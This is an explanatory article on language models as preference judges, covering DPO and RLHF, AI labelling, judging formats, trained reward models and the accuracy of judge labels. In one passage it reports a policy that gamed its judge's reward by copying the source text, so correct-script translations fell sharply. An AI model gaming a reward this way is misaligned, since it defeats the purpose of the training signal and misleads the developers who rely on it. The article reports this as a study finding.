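# Language models as judges for preference labelling: reliability, self-preference, and use in on-policy self-play training

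## Preference training and the place of the judge

Preference training is a late stage of training in which a language model learns from comparisons between responses. Developers first train a network to predict the next word across a large body of text, then fine-tune it on examples of instructions with good answers. The resulting model can hold a conversation, but it can answer any question in countless ways, many of them mediocre. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, but people can compare two answers and say which is better. Preference training uses these judgments to adjust the model's weights.

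Paid human workers supplied the preference labels at first, but language models now supply a large share of them. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that a leading model chose the preferred and rejected responses in most of the popular datasets for the simpler training methods. A language model prompted or trained to compare or score responses is called a judge, and its errors become part of what the next model learns.

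### One prompt through the loop

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. For a prompt x, the policy gives every possible response y a probability π(y|x). This is the product of the probabilities of the response's successive tokens (words or pieces of words), each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Sampling several times gives several different responses. For the prompt "Explain to a seven-year-old why the sky is blue," four samples might be: a plain account of sunlight scattering in the air, an accurate account that mentions wavelengths without explaining them, a charming story in which the sky reflects the sea, and a ramble about rainbows.

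An annotator ranks the four responses. Here the annotator is a judge, though it could be a person; theoretical papers use the broader term *preference oracle* for whatever supplies the probability that one response beats another. The developer keeps the best response as "chosen" and the worst as "rejected", and these two responses and the prompt form a *preference pair*. (Some recipes keep more pairs, since four ranked responses contain six.) A training step then shifts the weights so that the scattering explanation becomes more probable relative to the rejected response. After this process has been repeated for thousands of prompts, another round begins, in which the new policy generates answers and the annotator ranks them.

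If the annotator had ranked the sea story first for its charm, the training step would have run just as smoothly. Nothing later in the loop checks the label, and the first round's labels already influence the candidates in the second.

### From comparisons to scores

A ranking gives only an order, while training needs a quantity to optimise. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each response has a hidden score r and that the gap between two scores fixes the odds:

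P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic (or sigmoid) function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scattering explanation scores 2 and the wavelength explanation scores 1, the first wins with probability σ(1), about 0.73. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Giving each response a single score also rules out circular preferences, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, and some self-play methods drop this preference model for that reason.

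A *reward model* is a network that estimates these scores. Developers commonly build one by adding a small output layer to a language model, so that it reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. They fit it by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over many preference pairs. In the example above, this loss is 0.31 if the chosen response has the higher score and 1.31 if it has the lower score.

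The classic procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then trains the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write its objective as the average reward minus a penalty:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the *reference policy*, usually the model as it stood before preference training, and β controls how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the new policy π differs from the reference, and is zero when the two are identical. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over responses sampled from the new policy. If the reference gave two responses a probability of one half each and the new policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.8 · ln(1.6) + 0.2 · ln(0.4), or about 0.19.

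A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. Without the penalty, the policy will eventually produce responses that the reward model scores unreliably, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

### Direct Preference Optimization

RLHF in this form needs a separate reward model and a reinforcement learning run, which is costly and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around both. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by reward:

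π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But the equation can be turned round to express the reward through the policy:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term cancels. What remains is the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

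L = −average of log σ( β · log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − β · log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) )

The average runs over the preference pairs, where x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. Each ratio is the response's current probability divided by its probability under the reference policy. At the start of training the two policies are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is −ln(0.5), or 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen response while halving that of the rejected one, the expression inside σ rises to 0.139 and the loss on that pair falls to about 0.626.

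Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient of the DPO loss gives a pair more weight when the policy's own implied scores disagree with the label. That is sensible if the label is right, but if the annotator made a mistake and the policy had the order right, the mistaken pair gets extra weight. Lambert describes a variant, conservative DPO, that assumes a certain percentage of labels are wrong. This correction suits random errors better than consistent bias, which is the usual problem with judges.

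The second property is that the loss rewards only a wider gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Lambert points out that the probabilities of both often fall during training, with the rejected response's falling further. The lost probability shifts to other responses, possibly ones that no annotator saw.

### How AI labels replaced human ones

Using a model to supply preference labels took hold at the end of 2022. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) aimed to train a harmless assistant at Anthropic without human labels for harm. The researchers wrote roughly ten principles in plain language. An assistant criticised and revised its own answers using these principles, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the revisions. That model then produced two responses to each harmful prompt, and a language model judged which was better according to a given principle, in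 a multiple-choice format. The researchers combined these AI labels with human labels for helpfulness, trained a single preference model on them, and used it as the reward for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on earlier human labels for harmfulness.

That experiment changed several things at once, so it could not show whether AI labels were as good as human ones. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran the direct comparison at Google. A large version of the PaLM 2 model labelled pairs of responses, a reward model learned from the labels, and a much smaller PaLM 2 model served as the policy. Human raters then compared the outputs with those of the same small model before reinforcement learning:

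| Task and measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, win rate over the starting model | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue, win rate over the starting model | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue, share of responses rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

The small differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant. Even when the labeller was the same size as the policy, raters preferred the trained summariser to the starting model 68% of the time. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. These results made AI labelling credible, although the tasks were narrow and equal win rates do not mean that the models learned the same preferences from both sets of labels.

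Open-source developers still lacked preference data. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 instructions and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, respond to each. GPT-4 then scored the four responses together for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The dataset contains 255,864 responses and 340,025 preference pairs. It became a standard resource, and much of the self-play research of 2024 used its prompts.

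Price explains much of the shift from human to AI labels. Lambert puts a single human preference label at a dollar or more in 2026, sometimes above ten dollars, and an AI label at less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic preference data is the reverse. Collecting more labels averages out noise but not bias, because every label from the same judge repeats the same bias. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this formally as replacing the human probability of preferring one response with an AI proxy, so that the outcome depends on how closely the proxy matches that probability and how its bias affects later learning.

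### Fresh responses and borrowed ones

Developers choose where the responses come from as well as who labels them. A developer who trains a new model on UltraFeedback's pairs is using *off-policy* data, because other models wrote the responses and the new model might never write anything like them. *On-policy* data consists of responses sampled from the current policy or a very recent version of it. Rafailov and colleagues assumed that the pairs would come from the reference policy, but expected developers to reuse public datasets in practice.

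On-policy training can proceed in large rounds or almost continuously. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes online AI feedback, a method in which the policy generates two new responses at each training iteration and a prompted model picks one. Human annotators could hardly label responses that quickly, so on-policy training and AI judges have developed together.

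Researchers long disagreed about whether fresh data is worth the extra effort. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) opens by noting that some experiments had found online reinforcement learning important, while others had found fixed data sufficient. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) make a theoretical case for fresh data in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. Their argument depends on coverage, which is roughly how well the sampled responses represent those that the ideal policy would give. The coverage of a fixed dataset never changes, but a policy that has improved a little samples responses with better coverage, so its next batch of comparisons is more informative and the gains compound. In their simplified setting, cutting the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as many comparisons with fixed data,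 but only a constant number of additional comparisons with fresh data, provided each batch is large enough.

The proof assumes a perfect oracle. With a biased judge, a model that learns faster also converges sooner on whatever the judge favours. Kim and colleagues themselves warn that repeated training on one AI annotator can lead to overfitting or degeneracy.

Most experiments agree. *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual training, ran its DPO procedure on EuroLLM-9B, first with the model's own responses and then with those of the smaller aya-3B. The model's own responses improved results in 10 of 14 settings, while aya-3B's added at most 1.7 points and often nothing. *CroCo* attributes the difference to the origin of the data rather than its quality, though switching to a smaller model may well change both. A serious counterexample comes from Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025.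 Lambert reports that their developers took chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model in the same family, on the theory that the contrast within a pair matters more than which model wrote the responses.

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) stresses that fresh sampling also has a limit, because the policy can learn only from what it produces. The annotator will still pick a winner even if none of the four answers about the sky is good.

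### Who labels and who scores

Three kinds of model can replace the annotator. One is a *prompted general model*, such as GPT-4, which judges the candidate responses by following instructions, with no special training for the task. Lee and colleagues used the probabilities that PaLM 2 assigned to the answers "1" and "2" as a graded label, such as 0.6 to 0.4.

A *scalar reward model* reads one response at a time and returns a number, so scoring five candidates takes five passes and always gives a consistent ranking. It takes little compute to run, but Lee and colleagues observe that a reward model trained on the first policy's responses becomes stale as the policy starts to produce text unlike that training data. They also tried having the prompted model score each response directly, without a reward model. A scalar model may reproduce a prompted model's preferences. Cui and colleagues trained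 one on GPT-4's scores, so any policy trained against it learns indirectly from GPT-4.

A *pairwise preference model* takes the prompt and both responses together and estimates which response is better. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) built one called PairRanker in *LLM-Blender*, arguing that good responses often differ too subtly for separate scores to capture. Comparing every pair of five candidates in both orders takes twenty passes, and the results may not form a consistent ranking. In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) used PairRM, a descendant of PairRanker with only 0.4 billion parameters, as the annotator for training models with 7 and 8 billion.

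After the annotator's labels have been used in training, an *evaluator*, either a person or a model, judges whether the trained model has improved. Lee and colleagues used human raters, so PaLM 2 did not judge the model trained on its own labels. Wu and colleagues trained on PairRM's labels and reported results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which a GPT-4 model compares responses. If GPT-4 had also labelled the training pairs, a higher win rate could mean that the answers were better or only that they were closer to what GPT-4 prefers, and readers could not tell which from the score alone.

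## How a language model ranks candidate responses

To label a prompt, a developer puts the prompt, one or more candidate responses and judging instructions into a template and sends it to the judge. The judge generates text, a short program searches that text for a score or verdict, and a further step turns the results into preference pairs.

### Scores, comparisons and lists

A developer can ask the judge to score each response on its own, to compare two at a time, or to rank the whole list at once. The formats differ greatly in cost:

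| Format | Queries for K responses | 4 responses | 16 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single scores | K | 4 | 16 |
| All pairs, one order | K(K − 1)/2 | 6 | 120 |
| All pairs, both orders | K(K − 1) | 12 | 240 |
| Whole list | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a judge scores the four answers about the blue sky from 1 to 10. It gives 8 to both the plain account of scattering and the one that mentions wavelengths without explaining them, 6 to the sea story, and 3 to the ramble about rainbows. The two best answers tie, although the plain account suits a seven-year-old much better.

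Tied scores are very common. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values. Pairs of responses to the same prompt tied 67% of the time, and for 99% of prompts at least two responses shared the top score. Choosing the top-scored response, with ties broken at random, achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

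Comparing two responses side by side allowed GPT-5 to recover much of the missing information. On 7,000 pairs, it declared a tie in 3.9% of comparisons, whereas separate scores tied in 59.8%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. The advantage disappeared in a stricter test, in which GPT-5 compared all six pairs among four responses. Single scores achieved 80% of the possible improvement, while full comparison achieved 69% and used twice as many tokens. That test had only 40 prompts, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that good verdicts on single pairs do not necessarily produce a good ranking.

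Pairwise verdicts can contradict each other. A judge might prefer response A to B for its simplicity, B to C for its accuracy, and C to A for its charm. If all three beat a fourth response, each has two wins and none is best. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cycles in sets of four responses, and for contradictory ties, where A ties with B and B with C but A does not tie with C. It found a contradiction in 12% of sets with GPT-4o as judge and in 32% with the small Llama-3.2-3B. Most of the contradictions involved ties. GPT-4o's pairwise verdicts also disagreed with the scores it gave responses individually on 28% of pairs.

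Contradictions are more common when responses are close in quality. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo contradicted itself more often as the models it was comparing became more alike. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that these close comparisons often matter least for recovering the overall ranking. If so, the contradictions are less of a concern for leaderboards than for on-policy training, where one model writes all the candidates and many are bound to be close in quality.

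Ranking a whole list takes one query and lets the judge see every alternative. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o on MT-Bench, a set of questions and responses with human votes. The rankings matched the human votes on about 87% of the pairs they implied, compared with at most 84% when the judge scored each response separately. Of the listwise methods tested, ranking the whole list was the most sensitive to the order in which the responses appeared.

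A judge that scores a list of responses can also assign a score to the wrong one. In the template from *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), the judge writes a set of rubrics, an evaluation of each response and a score inside a numbered tag, and the program takes the tag's number as the number of the response. The program can detect a skipped response and ask again, but if the judge swaps two numbers, the output looks normal and the two responses get each other's scores. Some templates also forbid ties. Under the batch prompt in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the judge must never give two responses the same score, which produces an order even where there is no difference between them.

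Any format can fail if the judge never reaches its verdict. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge whose score on JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult pairs, fell from 88.3 to 83.7 under a limit of 4,096 tokens because the limit cut off some of its outputs. *MatrixReward* (2026) allows the judge up to three attempts at a valid answer and, if all three fail, gives every response in the group the same neutral reward.

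### What goes into the prompt

The simplest judge prompt contains only an instruction and two responses. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) uses this prompt as its baseline. Because this prompt does not define "better", developers add criteria, such as accuracy or clarity, and often a rubric that describes how a response meets them. For UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues gave GPT-4 a written description of every score from 1 to 5 on each of their four criteria.

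A rubric can also be a checklist for one particular prompt. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) has the judge consider one item at a time and answer "yes", "part" or "no", ignoring fluency unless the item concerns it. An item for the sky question might be "explains that air scatters sunlight". The sea story would fail this item even if it were charming. *MatrixReward* applies the same idea to comparisons. Each query names one criterion, and the prompt tells the judge to count length and formatting only if the criterion is about them. This approach requires a separate query for every item.

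A rubric helps only if it contains the right criteria. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) let models write their own principles before judging a set of difficult chat responses. Accuracy rose from 59.1% to 64.0% for Gemma-2-27B but did not improve for GPT-4o. With only the principles that had led to correct judgments, Gemma reached 68.0% and GPT-4o rose from 76.1% to 77.8%. These figures show how much good criteria help, but a developer who doesn't already have the right answers could not filter principles this way.

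Many prompts instruct the model to reason before giving its verdict. A language model generates text from left to right, so an explanation written after the verdict cannot influence it.

The last choice is whether to allow a tie. People choose this option fairly often. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% between pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous responses, and 21.1% for closely matched models. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 declared a tie on only 4.25% of queries, even though the category included cases where both responses were bad. If two answers are equal, a forced choice trains the policy on a difference that does not exist. But *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) points out that a judge can also miss a real difference by declaring a tie when one answer has more complete reasoning.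 In DPO, a tie yields no training pair.

### Verdicts and probabilities

Before a judge writes "A" or "B", it computes a probability for every possible next token. The *hard verdict* is the token it then produces, normally the most likely one. A developer with access to the probabilities can use them instead. If "A" has probability 0.54, "B" has 0.36 and all other tokens together have 0.10, the hard verdict is A. Rescaling the probabilities of "A" and "B" to sum to 1 gives A a probability of 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.6, which is a much less confident label.

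The same method works for scores. If p(k) is the probability of score k, the expected score is the sum of k · p(k) over the scale. Suppose the judge's distribution is 0.7 on 8 and 0.3 on 9 for the scattering account, and 0.7 on 8 and 0.3 on 7 for the wavelengths. Both hard scores are 8, but the expected scores are 8.3 and 7.7, which breaks the tie.

Wang, Zhang and Choi found that replacing the most likely score with the expected score raised accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of about 3,000 pairs in which one response is known to be better. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%. Ties explained most of the gap. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and on those pairs the expected score was higher for the better response 72% of the time. Widening the scale from 9 points to 99 did not reduce these ties.

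A judge's probabilities also help when it compares two responses. If the judge changes its verdict after the responses swap places, the two verdicts cancel out, even though it may have been confident in one and nearly undecided in the other. Averaging the probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict takes that difference into account. With a prompt that allowed ties, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 56.7% to 73.1%.

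Once a judge has written an argument for response A, it puts nearly all its probability on A, so the probabilities no longer show its earlier uncertainty. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that, with expected scores, writing a brief explanation before the score lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 79.3% to 72.7%. In direct comparisons, the explanation raised the same model's accuracy from 68.6% to 74.2% but slightly lowered GPT-4o's. These models date from 2024 and had no special training as judges, and their explanations were short.

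A developer who wants both reasoning and a graded label can sample several judgments and average them. Landesberg averaged five GPT-5 scores per response, which reduced ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29% but took five times as many queries. Landesberg also found that GPT-5's token probabilities were poorly calibrated, with an average error of 0.27, so a token-based label of 0.6 may not mean that the response is better 60% of the time. Asking GPT-5 to state the probability in words and figures reduced the error to 0.12.

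The gains in training have been smaller than the gains in accuracy. Wang, Song and colleagues built DPO pairs first from hard scores on a 5-point scale, then from expected scores on a 100-point scale. The change raised the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the evaluator's bias toward longer answers, from 19.1% to 20.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.8% to 18.5% for Qwen2.5-7B.

### From a ranking to training pairs

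Developers mostly use one of three rules to build preference pairs. They pair the best response with the worst, keep every pair whose score gap exceeds a minimum, or keep every pair with a winner.

For the sky answers, take the hard scores of 8, 8, 6 and 3 again. For the comparisons, suppose the judge gives the scattering account a probability of 0.8 against the wavelengths, the wavelengths 0.8 against the sea story, the sea story 0.55 against the scattering account, and each of the three 0.95 against the ramble. The rules then yield these pairs:

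| Rule | From the scores | From the comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | Scattering or wavelengths, by coin toss, over the ramble | No single best by wins; scattering over the ramble by average probability |
| Minimum margin | At 3 points: scattering, wavelengths and sea story, each over the ramble | At a probability of 0.7: every pair except sea story and scattering |
| All pairs | Five pairs, since the tied pair drops out | Six pairs, including sea story over scattering |

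The hard verdicts formed a cycle, but the average probabilities rank the responses, with scattering at 0.73, the wavelengths at 0.65, the sea story at 0.57 and the ramble at 0.05. Keeping all six pairs would leave the cycle in the training data. No set of scores can fit a cycle, so its three pairs would partly cancel each other out.

Pairing the best response with the worst is safe here because the rambling response ranks last under every method. However, this pairing discards most of the judge's output. The policy learns not to ramble, but it doesn't learn whether a true explanation should rank above a well-written false one.

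With more samples, the rule becomes more selective. *BEACON* (2025) describes a standard version that draws 16 responses per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B in each DPO round and keeps only the best- and worst-ranked. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025), a study of image generators, compared training on all six pairs from four images with training on only the pairs with the widest or narrowest gaps in quality. Wide gaps gave the strongest training signal, and narrow ones made results worse. For language models, however, *AIR* (2025) found that moderate gaps worked better than the largest ones.

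### Judges trained for the task

General-purpose language models learn to judge only as a side effect of other training. A *generative reward model*, by contrast, is trained to write an evaluation from which a program can extract a score or verdict. The difficulty in training one is finding examples with a known right answer.

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) trained a judge on synthetic preference pairs, without human preference labels. To make each pair, a model answered an instruction, then wrote a slightly different instruction and a good answer to that. The second answer was fluent but didn't address the original instruction, so it served as the worse response. The judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, evaluated each pair 15 times, and the researchers fine-tuned it on evaluations that had picked the right winner. They repeated this for five rounds.

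*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on 22,000 synthetic response pairs. The judge reasons at length and receives a reward of 1 if its verdict is correct. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples several evaluations of the same pair and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Although the judge was given no examples of reasoning, during training it learned to set out criteria, write its own reference answer and recheck the responses against it.

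Both methods brought large gains over prompting the same model, but mainly on one kind of test:

| Trained judge | RewardBench accuracy | Agreement with human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Evaluator, 70B | 75.4% → 88.3% | 77.8% → 78.9% (MT-Bench) |
| J1, 8B | 69.5% → 85.7% | 56.4% → 60.3% (Chatbot Arena) |
| J1, 70B | 85.4% → 93.3% | 65.9% → 66.3% (Chatbot Arena) |

The training pairs probably explain the difference. In each pair, one response is plainly wrong or irrelevant, and a judge can learn to identify that response without learning which of two competent answers people would prefer.

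A judge can score responses one at a time without frequent ties. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained an 8B judge to score this way, rewarding it when it gave the better response of a pair the higher score. On pairs with objectively correct answers, it gave both responses the same score only 9% of the time. The pairwise judge of the same size reversed its verdict in 29% of cases when the order of the responses was swapped, even after training with a reward for consistency.

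DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that Liu and colleagues built from Gemma-2-27B, writes principles for the query, critiques the responses and scores any number of them in one output. The last stage of training uses reinforcement learning to reward it for scoring the best response above all the others. This stage raised its average over four benchmarks from 68.8 to 69.9. Adding up the scores from 32 samples raised the average to 71.0, and using a second model to discard the weaker critiques raised it to 72.8. Together, these two uses of extra computation at judging time raised the average more than reinforcement learning did.

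Later work has extended this training method to particular tasks and to the reasoning itself. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains judges to use tools as they reason, and *JURIST* (2026) trains small judges to select correct code. *Judging the Justification* (2026) addresses a weakness that both share with J1, which is that a lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound argument when only the verdict is rewarded. Its method also checks whether the stated reasons are sound, cover what matters and support the decision, and it prefers the better rationale when several evaluations reach the right verdict.

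A judge that does well on a benchmark can still be an unsafe source of training signal. The judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* returned both scores and a forced ranking, and it had scored 88.3 on JudgeBench. After its developers trained a policy against it, the share of translations into English in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, often because the policy had copied the Indian-language source. They left that policy out of the released model.

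## How accurate judge labels are

A judge's label is accurate if it names the response that people would prefer or, for a question with a known answer, the correct response. Researchers have measured both kinds of accuracy, mostly on responses from several models. Labelling is harder in on-policy training because all the candidates come from one model.

### Agreement with people

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made an early systematic comparison of language model judges with people. They wrote 80 two-part questions in eight categories, such as writing, maths and coding, and collected answers from six models, ranging from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as an assistant. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and the result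 counted as a tie if it chose a different answer the second time. When GPT-4 and a person both chose a winner, they agreed 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two people. On another 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena users, GPT-4's agreement was 87%.

Leaving out ties removed about a third of the comparisons, probably the hardest ones. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Leaving out ties also hid differences between judges. On the Arena votes, GPT-3.5 and Claude had agreement rates of 83% and 84%, nearly as high as GPT-4's, but their rates covered only about half the votes, while GPT-4's covered 63%.

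GPT-4 can agree with people more often (85%) than they agree with each other (81%) without judging better than a person. Differences in individual taste lower the agreement between people, so a judge with average taste can agree with each person more often than they agree with each other. Suppose each person sides with the majority on 90% of pairs, independently of everyone else. Two people will then agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a judge that always sides with the majority will agree with each of them 90% of the time.

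The mix of pairs affects agreement even more. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. If 70 of 100 pairs are easy and 30 are hard, a judge that gets every easy pair right and guesses at random on the hard ones will agree with people on about 85. Some pairs are very easy. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), five judges preferred a complete answer to a truncated one 88% to 100% of the time.

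Researchers often correct for lucky guesses with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 0.5, so 85% gives κ = (0.85 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.70. Applying the same formula to the MT-Bench figures, with the chance levels that Zheng and colleagues give (50% without ties, 33% with them), yields:

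| Who is compared | Ties excluded | Ties included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 85%, κ = 0.70 | 66%, κ = 0.49 |
| Two people | 81%, κ = 0.62 | 63%, κ = 0.45 |

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but easy pairs can still raise it. The judge that tosses a coin on the hard pairs also has a kappa of 0.70 over all 100 pairs. Its guessing shows only when kappa is calculated separately for the 30 hard pairs, where it is 0.

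Newer judge models agree well with experts when the criterion is explicit. For *Legal Research Bench* (2026), legal experts and several judge models graded research agents' work against a rubric. Kappa with the experts was 0.726 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.715 for GPT-5.4. Dropping four questions on which nearly all the labels were the same lowered GPT-5.4's kappa only to 0.705, so those questions do not explain the agreement.

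Comparisons of whole responses give lower figures. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), experts agreed with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 55% to 84%. The same paper cites 64.7% agreement between people on similar judgments. *AISE-Bench* (2026) used 173 pairs of academic answers with similar lengths, so that judges couldn't rely on length. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.77 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.73 on its measure of pairwise agreement, where 0.5 is chance. For text and images together, *Multimodal RewardBench 2* reports accuracy of 66% to 75% for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and above 90% for people, on pairs chosen because experts agreed about them.

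None of these results for whole responses beats GPT-4's 85% from 2023, although the newer judges are far stronger. The tasks differ, but a likely reason is that the responses have improved too, and two good answers are harder to rank than a good one and a bad one.

### Accuracy when the answer is known

Human votes are a poor standard for judging a difficult proof or program, because a hurried reader may choose the more plausible answer over the correct one. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using questions with checkable answers. They sampled several responses to each question from GPT-4o, graded them automatically, and kept only questions with at least one right and one wrong response. This produced 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. A second model checked the grades so that correct answers in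 an unusual format would not count as wrong.

Each judge compared every pair of responses in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as an error. A judge that guessed at random each time would score about 25%, and one that always chose the first response would score zero. This scoring rule helps explain why several judges fine-tuned for the task scored below 40%.

Nandakishore (2026), in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, tested newer open models on the same benchmark. The table combines those results with the ones from Tan and colleagues and adds the judge from *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*:

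| Judge | JudgeBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, replies of at most 64 tokens | 61.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (scalar reward model) | 76.4% |
| Judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* | 88.3% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Nandakishore ran Qwen3-32B in one order only, which raises the chance level to 50%, and the 64-token limit left it almost no room to reason. Reasoning can make a large difference, as Tan and colleagues raised o3-mini's score from 70.6% to 80.9% just by changing its reasoning effort from low to high. The Skywork model's result shows that a small model trained on preference data can compete with much larger prompted ones.

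*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, and leading models scored about 20 points lower on it. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In five of the domains the judge must find the one good response among four, so guessing scores 25%. An 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored highest at publication, with 84.1%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5% and Claude Opus 4 at 76.5%. The hardest domain was precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, where Claude Opus 4 found the only compliant response 42% of the time.

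Even this benchmark depends partly on judges. Malik and colleagues had two language models check each response to the factuality questions and kept the label if the models agreed. If both models made the same error, the benchmark would treat the wrong label as correct.

In October 2026 Nandakishore found that the 8B Skywork model scored 87.6% on RewardBench 2 and Qwen3-32B scored 73.2%, excluding the domain where questions have several good answers. Their scores rose to 95.0% and 82.7% when the same material was arranged in pairs. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found a similar drop in accuracy when judges of research agents had to pick the best of several candidates. A developer who keeps the best of many samples should therefore expect a higher error rate than in pairwise tests.

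A reward model that scores well on a benchmark can still produce a poor policy. Malik and colleagues found that training could produce a much worse policy when the reward model and the policy came from different model families, regardless of the reward model's benchmark rank.

### Why samples from one policy are harder to rank

When two responses come from different models, a judge can pick the right winner without checking the content, because one model may be much weaker or have a recognisable style. Samples from a single policy give fewer such clues because they share a style, a level of ability and many of the same mistakes. Tan and colleagues drew each JudgeBench pair from one model for this reason.

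Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% when judging pairs of GPT-4o's responses and 44.8% on 270 pairs of its own. A policy that labels its own samples is in a similar position, but this test exaggerates the problem. It keeps only questions that the model writing the responses answers inconsistently, and a model that cannot reliably solve a question will often struggle to judge answers to it.

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, then used GPT-4 to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4's verdict stayed the same only 65% of the time. The other 35% were not all mistakes, because some of the answers were so similar that people could not have told them apart.

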